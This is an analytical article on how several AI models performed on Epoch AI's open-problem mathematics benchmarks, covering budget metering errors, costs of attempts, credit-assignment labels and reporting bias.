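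The choice of problems is subjective, and they are not entirely independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new insight might settle several at once.

Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It worked alone in OEIS Open's more elaborate scaffold, with Lean, computer algebra, subagents and an offline library of papers. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none.

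A difference between two solved problems and none could easily be luck, but Adamczewski and Bloom later gave Astra more attempts at the same two problems. Counting the original run, it solved them in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. The other four models failed on both, so Astra's advantage on these two problems is almost certainly real.

### The wrong meter

Epoch metered Astra's spending at about half its real prices, so attempts that stopped at a metered $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions found within $300 at real prices.

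Adamczewski and Bloom could not correct the spending figures Astra had been shown during the run. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. With almost half its budget apparently remaining, a model might reasonably keep exploring when it should be finishing its proof, so the score of two may be slightly too low. They accepted this because the alternative was to discard the run.

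### What more attempts found

Adamczewski and Bloom also retried the problems with larger budgets and different versions of the scaffold. These attempts followed no fixed protocol and don't count towards the score. Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
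| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if deleting very few connections makes any finite part two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of n whole numbers have far more than log n different prime factors between them | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | A network with enough connections contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
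| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, some two-sided pattern becomes unavoidable at about nᵅ connections | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of n positive integers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

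When Astra solved the same problem more than once, its arguments often differed. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Astra's success on these problems evidently did not depend on happening to find one particular argument.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each. But the failed attempts cost about $560 each, so the run must have cost nearer $37,000.

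The additional attempts cost more than $180,000 and settled only two new conjectures, 548 and 571, not counting problem 1, which Astra had already disproved in the original run, though over budget. The two successful attempts cost just $363 and $617. Almost all the rest of the spending went on failures, so reporting only the cost of a success can be misleading.

Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total. An average of about three attempts is too few to show that Astra can't resolve a conjecture. A model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

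### From 2 conjectures to 17

On 1 September, Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon". That description was soon outdated. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. Some of these solutions came from Epoch's own attempts, and many of the others came from a large OpenAI release.

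OpenAI's release on 6 October contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If all 372 problems count as solved, the success rate was about 9%. Earlier announcements did not include the number of problems attempted, which is needed to calculate such a rate. However, the problems in this release varied in difficulty, and OpenAI chose them itself.

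Seventeen out of 68 is 25%, against 3% for Astra in the benchmark. But Astra had one attempt and a small budget, while the 17 successes came from everyone who tried, by any method and with any number of attempts. Part of the gap would exist even if nobody had used a better model than Astra.

More computing per problem probably explains some of the gap too. Epoch's extra attempts raised Astra's total from two to five, but they suggest that reaching 17 this way would be very expensive. OpenAI cannot have spent as much on most problems as it did on Navier–Stokes, because 4,000 problems at $6.5 million each would cost $26 billion.

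A better scaffold is a less likely explanation. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Epoch's scaffold already offered subagents and persistent memory, which is apparently more than OpenAI needed. Access to recent papers might have made a difference, since Epoch's library stops in 2022. Literature access made no difference on OEIS Open, but Bloom's problems have a much richer literature than those conjectures.

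Astra may have solved fewer problems because it had to write every proof in Lean. Its $300 had to cover both finding an argument and formalising it, whereas OpenAI did these separately for Navier–Stokes. According to Epoch AI, the original proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. Willison's estimate implies a price of about $50 per million output tokens, so $300 buys at most six million tokens. At ten tokens a line, 1.2 million lines would need twelve million. A model that found the unit distance proof in this benchmark would therefore have scored zero unless it also found a much shorter way to formalise it.

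This cannot be the whole explanation. The proof of problem 548 is short and elegant, yet Astra found it only once in three attempts, so the main difficulty was having the idea. OpenAI published Lean proofs with its October papers. If the Lean proofs of Bloom's problems are short, formalisation was probably not the main obstacle there either.

The main reason is most likely a stronger model. By early September OpenAI was training one that it called significantly more capable than Astra, and it had good reason to use that model or a successor for the October release. The 9% success rate came mostly from single prompts, so a better model is a more natural explanation than a cleverer procedure. In Epoch's fixed set-up, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra had already raised the number of solutions from zero to two.

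A direct test would be to run the October model in Epoch's scaffold with the same $300 budget. A second run could give Astra a separate budget for formalisation. Both tests become harder as the solutions spread, because later models may learn them in training. Epoch can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends, but each exclusion shrinks the benchmark. If a future model's training data included everything published by the end of October, only 51 of the 68 conjectures would remain.

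### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch's other benchmark of open problems avoids the work of formalisation because its solutions are objects that an ordinary program can check. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to try them all.

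Mathematicians place each problem in one of four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI hopes to use a stable set of problems to measure what share AI can solve. It also wants to see whether AI can develop new theory, since even the most impressive results up to July 2026 used known techniques.

Unlike FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark does not give each model a percentage score. Epoch AI retires a problem once anyone has solved it, because a later model could look up the answer. The benchmark can therefore record what AI has achieved but is not much use for comparing models released at different times.

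Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes a pilot set of 14 open problems. In the first tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think received simple prompts in their web apps. They generally solved the warm-up versions, whose answers mathematicians already knew, but showed little promise on the open problems. They sometimes kept optimising numerically when the problem probably needed a new concept, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it. By July, Epoch was giving each model four runs with Python, a command line and web search.

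### Who solved it?

After the hypergraph construction, which Epoch later removed, two more notable solutions came in August. One settled the problem of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have exactly the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23, an exceptional finite group. This problem was rated a "major advance" in the pilot. The other solution was the Hadamard matrix.

On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, although people and AI had worked on it together and one author said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. A day later, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, because a researcher at Anthropic had credited a team of three people and Claude. The two collaborations received opposite labels largely because of how their authors described the work.

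In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. Under the old policy, they would have counted as human solutions. The number of problems "solved by AI" can therefore rise without any new mathematics, and it is meaningful only if the rule for assigning credit is also given.

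In July, Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces. The other, the pilot's example of a "breakthrough", asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be untied by letting it pass through itself exactly once. In September, Epoch removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample exists. Models' failures on these problems are very weak evidence about their ability.

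Some of the reporting bias that Tao described could also return. In June, Epoch stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website. Companies can buy access to the checking programs and test their own models privately, and Epoch's terms require them to report any success. As of July, OpenAI was the only buyer. The list of problems is public, so outsiders can still see which remain unsolved, but they can't see how often a company has tried them.

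Epoch said in July that it hoped to run elicitation experiments on the benchmark, for example by copying techniques from recent discoveries. Most runs on open problems fail whatever the set-up, so such an experiment could easily find nothing. The two problems solved in August offer a better chance, because they are known to be solvable and models whose training data ends in June cannot have learned the solutions. Epoch could test one such model with web search off, using Epoch's standard prompt in half the runs and OpenAI's 64-agent cycle double cover prompt, adapted to the problem, in the other half. Each half would get the same total budget.
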